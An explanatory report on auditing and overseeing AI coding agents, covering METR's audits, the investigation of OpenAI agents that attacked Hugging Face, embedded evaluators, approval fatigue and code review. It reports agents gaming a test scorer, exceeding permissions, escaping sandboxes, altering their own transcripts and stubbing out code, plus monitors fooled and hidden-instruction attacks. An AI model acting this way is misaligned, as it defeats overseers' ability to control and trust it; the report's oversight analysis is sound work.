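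Most customers can't run the second step at full strength. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers keep their attack programs private because criminals could misuse them. Customers would have to rely on the vendor's tests of the model and run a smaller test of their own settings, tools and instructions. They would also need notice of each update and the option to stay on the old version until they finish testing.

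Some problems appear only after a test has ended. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after an initial 24-hour review. It recommends releasing models in stages and renewing their authorisation regularly. A company could start an updated coding agent on a few low-risk repositories with read-only keys, then extend its access as logs of real sessions accumulate.

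## What can an outside auditor establish?

Most customers can't repeat a vendor's tests at full strength, and they can't see how the vendor's own staff use and monitor its agents. An outside auditor can check some of this for them. How much the auditor can establish depends on the question, the evidence the vendor provides and what the auditor is allowed to publish.

### Four kinds of audit

| Kind | Question | Main evidence |
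|---|---|---|
| Certification | Does the company have suitable controls, and does it follow them? | Policies, records, interviews with staff |
| Periodic assessment | What could the agents used inside a company do, and would anyone stop them? | Internal models, tests, private information about use and monitoring |
| Investigation | What happened in one incident, and why? | Transcripts, messages, interviews with staff |
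| Audit required by law | Does the company meet its legal duties? | Whatever the law entitles the auditor to see |

Suppose the agent in the failing-test job followed the customer's hidden text and uploaded a file of invoices. A certificate could show that the agent's vendor had a procedure for handling reports of such incidents. An investigation could establish which text the agent followed and which safeguard failed. A periodic assessment might reveal that similar agents had done the same elsewhere. A legal audit could determine whether a company had broken a rule, but only if a rule covered the case.

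### What a certificate covers

Business customers often ask software vendors for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. SOC 2 is an accountant's report, not a certificate. It always covers security, and the vendor can add other subjects, such as privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

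ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company following it assesses its risks, chooses controls and justifies any standard controls it leaves out. ISO 42001, published in 2023, takes a similar approach to AI. The company assesses the risks and effects of the AI systems it builds or uses, and assigns responsibility for them.

For a coding agent, these documents can be evidence that only authorised staff at the vendor can read customers' sessions and that someone reviews changes to the vendor's systems. This is useful because everything the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model.

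Security audits offer much less evidence about what the agent does. An auditor can confirm that the vendor commissions a penetration test every year without judging whether the testers adapted their attacks to the defenses or whether the model has changed since. The vendor also decides which part of its business the audit covers, so a report on its cloud service may leave out the program that runs on a developer's laptop. SOC 2 reports normally list controls that customers must run themselves, so the vendor's report is still accurate if a customer leaves the sandbox off.

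ISO 42001 is the most relevant of the three, but it certifies how a company manages AI, not the security of its products. A well-managed company can still release a model that follows hidden instructions, or a sandbox that sends a key to the wrong address.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, has tried auditing agents more directly. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model before release, and plans to do so again.

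Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about how staff used AI, how they monitored it and how fast its capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its private information could appear in the public report, which METR then wrote.

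METR mainly examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

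METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reports that agents finished some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were weaker at stealth and strategic judgment. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or went beyond their permissions to finish the job or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

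The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped sandboxes or gained access rights they weren't supposed to have. METR collected these cases from several sources, including companies' own disclosures, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents do this.

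The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. An agent does much of its planning in its chain of thought, which monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same without being caught. This may change, since OpenAI already finds GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

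The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But the other terms favoured them:

- A company could withdraw without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
- It could remove or anonymise any private information about itself.
- METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.

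METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability". METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this influenced its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer can't use the report to choose between Claude Code and Codex on safety.

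### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms in unusual detail:

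| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Staff | Two people from METR and one from Redwood |
| Time on site | Six days, over three visits |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers, in some depth |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
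| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms |

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded several others:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
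- whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
- how their training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the breach went
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

The last of these is probably what OpenAI's customers would most like to know.

#### What more access added

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample is useful for studying the attack, but it would miss agents that helped plan it without doing anything that matched the search.

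OpenAI invited the team back twice, in part because the team's draft reports had pointed out gaps in the data. By the third visit, OpenAI had added 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. It chose these by searching for agents that had used the main message board, which the agents had set up without permission. To check how complete the evidence was, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

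The extra visits also corrected mistakes. For example, the team had thought a word that appeared throughout the messages referred to a project stage, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding, so a report written after the planned two days would have been less accurate.

#### What the investigators found

The transcripts show that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, reported instead that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Protecting those solutions better wouldn't have removed the agents' main motive.

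The test also unintentionally encouraged cheating. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into using the required method, and agents given these impossible tasks searched widely for another way to pass. A coding agent could face the same problem if a developer asked it to make a faulty test pass.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Their instructions clearly limited them to one method, and many discussed that limit at length while looking for ways around it. Hugging Face couldn't have learned this from its own logs.

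#### How reliable the evidence was

Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. METR found no sign of larger changes but couldn't rule them out. It had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, where it might have looked for independent records to compare with the transcripts, and had to ask OpenAI for each set of data.

Many transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team corrected these errors but expects others remain.

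GPT-5.6 Sol was also a subject of the investigation, since it powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and could make malicious actions sound innocent. METR saw no case of the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. Using a model from another company would have removed the direct conflict of interest, though that model could have shared some of the same weaknesses.

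The findings therefore don't all deserve the same confidence. A person can read a quoted message and judge what it means, but the share of agents that did something usually comes from an AI classifier, and METR gives examples of cases its classifiers missed. Still, METR says nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without such tools.

#### A full investigation by METR's own standard

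In July, shortly before its first visit, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. The Decoder's summary makes it possible to compare what METR wanted with what it got:

| What METR's proposal asks for | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | Most of the relevant activity, with small gaps in most transcripts |
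| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said it had deactivated the unreleased model, including for its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't rerun the model to test what had caused the behaviour.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report covers the events before and after the attack, including the company's late discovery of it, but omits the exact prompt given to the agents. METR didn't see that report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims. Readers therefore have an outside account of how the agents behaved, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account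 of how well it responded.

### Critics and METR's defence

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the investigation was incomplete because it took only six days and relied heavily on unreliable AI tools. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it took these facts from METR's report and one of the investigators.

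METR calls the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI invited outsiders while its own investigation was still running, shared over a thousand transcripts and answered questions freely. METR states that, apart from omissions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One marked omission concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased others.

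METR had another reason to accept the terms. If the first company to invite investigators suffers badly for it, others may not invite any. METR says this concern affected its judgment during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

This is a good defence of the findings METR published. It is less convincing on completeness, because a reader can't know what a stricter investigator would have insisted on including.

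### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies had started doing this by late November, but on very different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
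| Internal access | Company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data and documents for each project |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Some assessors can talk to pre-approved staff and ask for others |
| Publication | No veto, and removals only in narrow categories | Rules differ between assessors, and OpenAI can request removals |

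#### Anthropic

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees work at Anthropic. If Anthropic removes something from their work, METR can say what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Outside evaluators with less access have fewer rights, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need its permission to publish.

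Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, adds that METR can't normally see customer data, exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models. The limit on customer data protects code that customers give to Claude Code, but it may also prevent METR from checking how the product behaves in customers' sessions. METR can still study how Anthropic's own staff use the product.

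Six people can examine only a small part of a company like Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says they will struggle even to keep up with the internal documents. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. A bank also can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary.

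Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled what such evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. According to Clubic, Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture's other business is much larger, so it may not depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose Anthropic as a client.

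#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a separate task:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement.
- Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether OpenAI would notice.
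- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's test of the monitoring would be the most useful for judging oversight of coding agents, because an outsider who deliberately misbehaves could supply cases of known misbehavior, which real sessions don't provide.

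Critics say these terms give assessors much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

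Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes its rule on conversations, which bars Apollo from publishing what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

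Such a rule protects OpenAI from rumours and still lets readers know that something is missing, but it helps only if employees are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

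Zvi also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That matters because OpenAI staff saw warnings before the Hugging Face attack and didn't act on them, and testing a model can't reveal that kind of failure.

Auditors and companies also negotiate over when findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as penetration testers normally allow. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that the company broke its own rules in the past, because extra time can't undo the breach.

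### Pledges and laws

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 extended the idea to more companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, and evaluators still face conflicts of interest and an unequal relationship with the companies. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments, but a company can still choose a narrow audit.

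A law could set a minimum level of access for auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The Act concerns matters such as illegal content, so its audits don't establish whether a coding agent is safe, but it shows that lawmakers can make access part of an audit requirement.

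State measures on AI auditing, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry, raise the same questions about who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what the public learns. A registry can help a company find an auditor, but being listed doesn't by itself give the auditor a right to see anything.

Courts and regulators can also obtain evidence. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that a voluntary auditor could only request. But it examines alleged violations of the law after the harm, may take years and can end in a settlement that keeps much of the evidence private.

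### Access rights in finance and aviation

Financial auditors and accident investigators do comparable work but have much stronger rights. The table uses two examples: company auditors in Britain and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States.

| | Company auditor | Accident investigator | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right to the accounts at any time and to answers from staff | A legal right to enter the site, inspect records and demand evidence | Whatever OpenAI agreed to share |
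| Scope | Law and professional standards | The investigators decide | Agreed questions, with the dates set by OpenAI |
| Payment | The company pays | The government pays | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models |
| Publication | A signed opinion, with the working papers kept private | A public report on the probable cause | A public report after OpenAI's removals |

Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't separate strong audits from weak ones. But Britain's Companies Act 2006 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give an auditor misleading information. An auditor who leaves a listed company must also state the reasons in writing, whereas METR offered a silent exit in its pilot.

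Other kinds of audits and investigations also keep evidence secret. Financial auditors don't publish a client's records, and US law restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings. Outsiders accept these limits more easily because the auditor or investigator has seen the evidence and the company couldn't choose what to show them.

Aircraft accident investigators also need the manufacturer's help. The manufacturer can take part in the US National Transportation Safety Board's fact-finding, much as OpenAI's researchers explained their data to METR, but it has no part in deciding the probable cause. OpenAI's agreement also left the conclusions to METR. The main difference is that METR, unlike the board, couldn't demand more evidence or widen the questions.

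Aviation regulators also decide in advance what an airliner's flight recorder must store, an advantage that access rights alone wouldn't provide. The OpenAI transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and the company said it couldn't reconstruct them all with the time and computing available. The investigators had to estimate the timestamps and check their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

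A company that uses coding agents can arrange stronger audit terms for its own systems. It can give an auditor its telemetry, sandbox settings and code history, let the auditor choose which sessions to examine, and agree not to block the findings. The auditor cannot examine the vendor's models and monitoring unless the vendor agrees, and a small customer has little power to insist.

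## Can human approval and code review fill the gaps?

A small customer can't force its vendor to accept an audit, but it can decide what the agent may do and which changes enter its code. The four practices rely on people for these decisions. Someone has to approve a sandboxed agent's access to a new host, and an analyst receives the monitor's alerts. A sandbox can't stop an agent from writing a harmful line in an otherwise ordinary edit, so someone has to read the edit.

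### What the standards require

For the most sensitive actions, NIST describes dual authorisation, in which two authorised people must approve a command before it runs. Each organisation chooses which commands need this, and NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely. A coding agent's permission prompt is a much weaker control because it requires approval from only one person, usually the developer who wants the job finished.

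PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires manual code reviews to be done by someone who knows secure coding and did not write the code. Management must then approve the reviewed change before release. This summary relies on WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, an unofficial copy of the standard. WithPCI also reproduces a note that allows automated review instead.

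SLSA is a set of graded requirements for protecting software from tampering. At the top level of its *Source* track, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. They must approve the final version, so any later edit needs another review.

Separation of duties means that no single party can both make and approve a sensitive change. According to NIST's text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", meaning that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

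NIST's version of dual authorisation for system changes requires two qualified people to approve and carry out a change, and makes both accountable for it, according to myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*.

### How carefully do developers approve actions?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a developer who has approved a hundred safe commands has learned that reading them rarely changes the answer. This is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal after many repetitions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue.

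The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Plans are easier to judge than single commands, and users see them less often. However, many of those rejections are probably about the approach rather than security.

Many developers also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Almost half of command-line users have written a rule allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything.

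Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Anthropic compared their decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier model checks each action. The totals and two of the inner figures below are Anthropic's, and the other two follow by subtraction:

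| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Combining the testers' decisions with auto mode's would have stopped only six more dangerous commands than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue explains only some of their misses.

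The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably lowered their score. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

But the test was easy in one respect, because the danger was visible in the prompt. In the failing-test job, even a developer who reads every prompt carefully might see only a request to install a package, not the package's installation scripts or the hidden text in the customer's issue that led the agent to choose it. IBM's testers found the same problem in the GitHub assistant, where tagging an issue counted as consent to instructions the user couldn't see.

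### The case for automated approval

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. Its classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment. At Anthropic, someone once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than requested. A tired developer could easily have missed the excess access, since the command did provide access to the billing data.

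Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. This supports the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and developers normally choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

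Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the classifier to the first set.

Another test, by the testing company Trajectory Labs, shows little about what the classifier adds. The company made 720 attempts to mislead agents with hidden instructions, and none worked on the three Claude models it ran in auto mode. But with prompts off and no extra safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so most of the resistance must have come from the models themselves.

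If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. Developers therefore get fewer and harder questions, which is probably a better use of their attention, though Anthropic gives no figures on how well they answer them. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

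Fewer prompts may also mean more code to review. Among Anthropic's business customers, developers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Some of that difference may be because busier developers choose auto mode, but someone has to review the extra changes either way.

### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

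| Measure | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more active developers, so its total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, leaving each with about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

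A reviewer with five hours could spend 30 minutes on each of ten changes, but only 15 on each of twenty. The median change at this company also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the reviewer's time per line would fall from about 51 seconds to about 15. The reviewer could instead spend the full 30 minutes on each of ten changes and leave the other ten to a machine. The company both reduced review time per line and left some changes to a machine.

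He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, despite the small fall, and the share of changes that developers later reversed also stayed stable. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence about security, because people only reverse a change after they notice a problem. If the agent in the failing-test job added a line that copied each invoice to an outside address, the pull request would count as a success until someone found the line. The researchers warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

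When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The decline in human review seems to come from the volume of changes rather than from reviewers being more lenient with AI-written code, and it also affects code that people write themselves.

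*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. The median gap in human review rates between AI and other pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. This suggests that a few very productive people account for most of the gap. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes, so agents can't be the whole explanation.

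Some open-source projects do even less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A cautious project would review occasional contributors more closely, since it knows less about them.

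### A million lines in 11 days

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time and that the work took 11 days from start to merge. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a model that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

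The final change added just over a million lines. To read them all in those 11 days, Sumner would have had to read about 64 lines a minute, day and night. He used several other checks instead:

- He spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to the translation, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
- One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and not the author's reasoning.
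- Bun's existing tests had to pass on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. The tests were in a third language, so they worked on both versions.
- Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences.

He also watched for recurring mistakes and changed the agents' instructions when he found one. Once, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. In this case, his main contribution was noticing a pattern across many changes, which someone reading one change at a time could miss.

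Sumner reports that the translation caused 19 known regressions, all of which he has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the step was removed too. Two reviewing agents and the test suite failed to catch that mistake.

Claude Code has used the new version since June. Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. Wide use with few complaints is good evidence that the translation works, though it might not reveal a security flaw.

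Few projects have such favourable conditions. The old program defined the correct behaviour, and no attacker was trying to insert malicious code. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, and a test of invoice totals wouldn't detect a line that also sends the invoices to a stranger.

### Two reviewers that share a weakness

In the failing-test job, the developer could start the agent, read its pull request and merge it. If the agent used the developer's token, the code host would show the developer as the author and could require someone else's approval. If the agent had its own account, the host might accept the developer as an independent reviewer, and the record would show two names even though only one person was involved.

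Giving the agent a separate account can therefore weaken review, even though it makes the logs clearer, unless the company also changes its merge rules. PCI DSS may not settle whether the developer can review the agent's code, since a company could argue that the agent is the "originating code author" and the developer is someone else. SLSA's top level requires a second human to approve the change, because an agent isn't a trusted person.

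SLSA allows an organisation to exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, provided that no one can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. It gives Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, as an example. The spirit of that condition would be hard for a coding agent to meet, because even if its code is fixed, the developer writes its instructions, and a stranger who files an issue may be able to change what it does.

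Having a second copy of the same model review the code has some advantages. Sumner thinks the copy that wrote the code is biased towards getting it accepted, as a human author would be, and a fresh copy doesn't have that history. If the reviewer gets only the change, hidden text in the customer's issue can't mislead it unless the first agent copies that text into the code. But without the issue, the reviewer is less able to tell whether the change does what the customer asked.

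Separation of duties protects against fraud because two employees have to agree to commit it, and either one may refuse or report the other. A second copy of the same model doesn't provide this protection, because both copies can make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction without any agreement. Rotating the approvers, as NIST suggests for people, doesn't help if every approver is the same model.

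It is unclear how often reviewing agents that share a model miss the same mistakes. The Bun regressions show that two reviewing agents can miss the same mistake, but human reviewers might have missed it too. A better test would plant the same faults in many changes and compare how many are caught by a reviewer using the same model, a reviewer using another company's model, and a person. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a company would be wise to count several copies of one model as a single reviewer.

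A company can also separate the agent's permissions from those of the people who work with it. STIG Viewer quotes NIST's advice that staff who manage access shouldn't also manage the audit records. Similarly, an agent that can open a pull request shouldn't be able to merge it, change the merge rules or edit the logs. The code host can enforce these limits no matter how persuasive the agent's explanation is.

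### Which changes still need a person?

Automated review doesn't tire and can cover every change. In the Bun translation, for example, a reviewing agent caught an error that would have made the program free the same memory twice. The code compiled and looked plausible, so a hurried human could easily have approved it.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may merge without human approval, and tracking the code that people no longer review. The reviewer with five hours and twenty changes could spend 48 minutes on each of the five that affect payments, logins, keys or the automatic build. That leaves an hour to check four randomly chosen changes from the other fifteen, at 15 minutes each.

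The company should choose the five by fixed rules, such as which files a change touches, not by the agent's own description of the risk. The random checks can catch harmful changes that may look routine, and they give the company some idea of what its automated reviewer misses. This plan still leaves eleven changes that no person reads. If that is unacceptable, the company needs more reviewers or fewer changes.

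### Who answers for a harmful change?

Dismissal and legal liability deter people because people can foresee them and want to avoid them. Neither deters a coding agent, so a company has to rely on measures that prevent harm directly.

The company can revoke a misled agent's access, for instance. NIST tells organisations to disable the accounts of users who pose a significant risk, including people "through whom adversaries will cause harm", a description that also fits a misled agent. But suspending one agent won't make the others more careful, and if they run the same model, the same text can still mislead them. The company may have to suspend them all, whereas it would rarely suspend all its staff because one of them clicked on a bad link.

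Retraining comes closest to a lasting correction because it changes every copy of the model, but normally only the vendor can do it. Most customers can only change the instructions, as Sumner did when the agents wrote empty functions. An instruction may work faster than a warning to an employee, but the agent may ignore it in a later session.

A person has to remain answerable for what the agent does. Somebody has to compensate a customer whose invoices leak, explain the decision to a court or regulator, and have a reason to stop the agent when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who often runs three or four sessions at once without approving each action, but who switches back and checks the work himself when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. This is one anecdote from a vendor, but it makes sense that people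 take more care when colleagues will hold them responsible for the result.

Holding reviewers accountable doesn't give them more time, however. If a company doubles the number of changes without adding reviewers, every approval can still carry a person's name, but that person may have had no realistic chance of finding a harmful line. Managers who set the output target and administrators who chose the permission mode should share the responsibility. Otherwise the company can blame the reviewer for each failure without changing the workload that made it likely.
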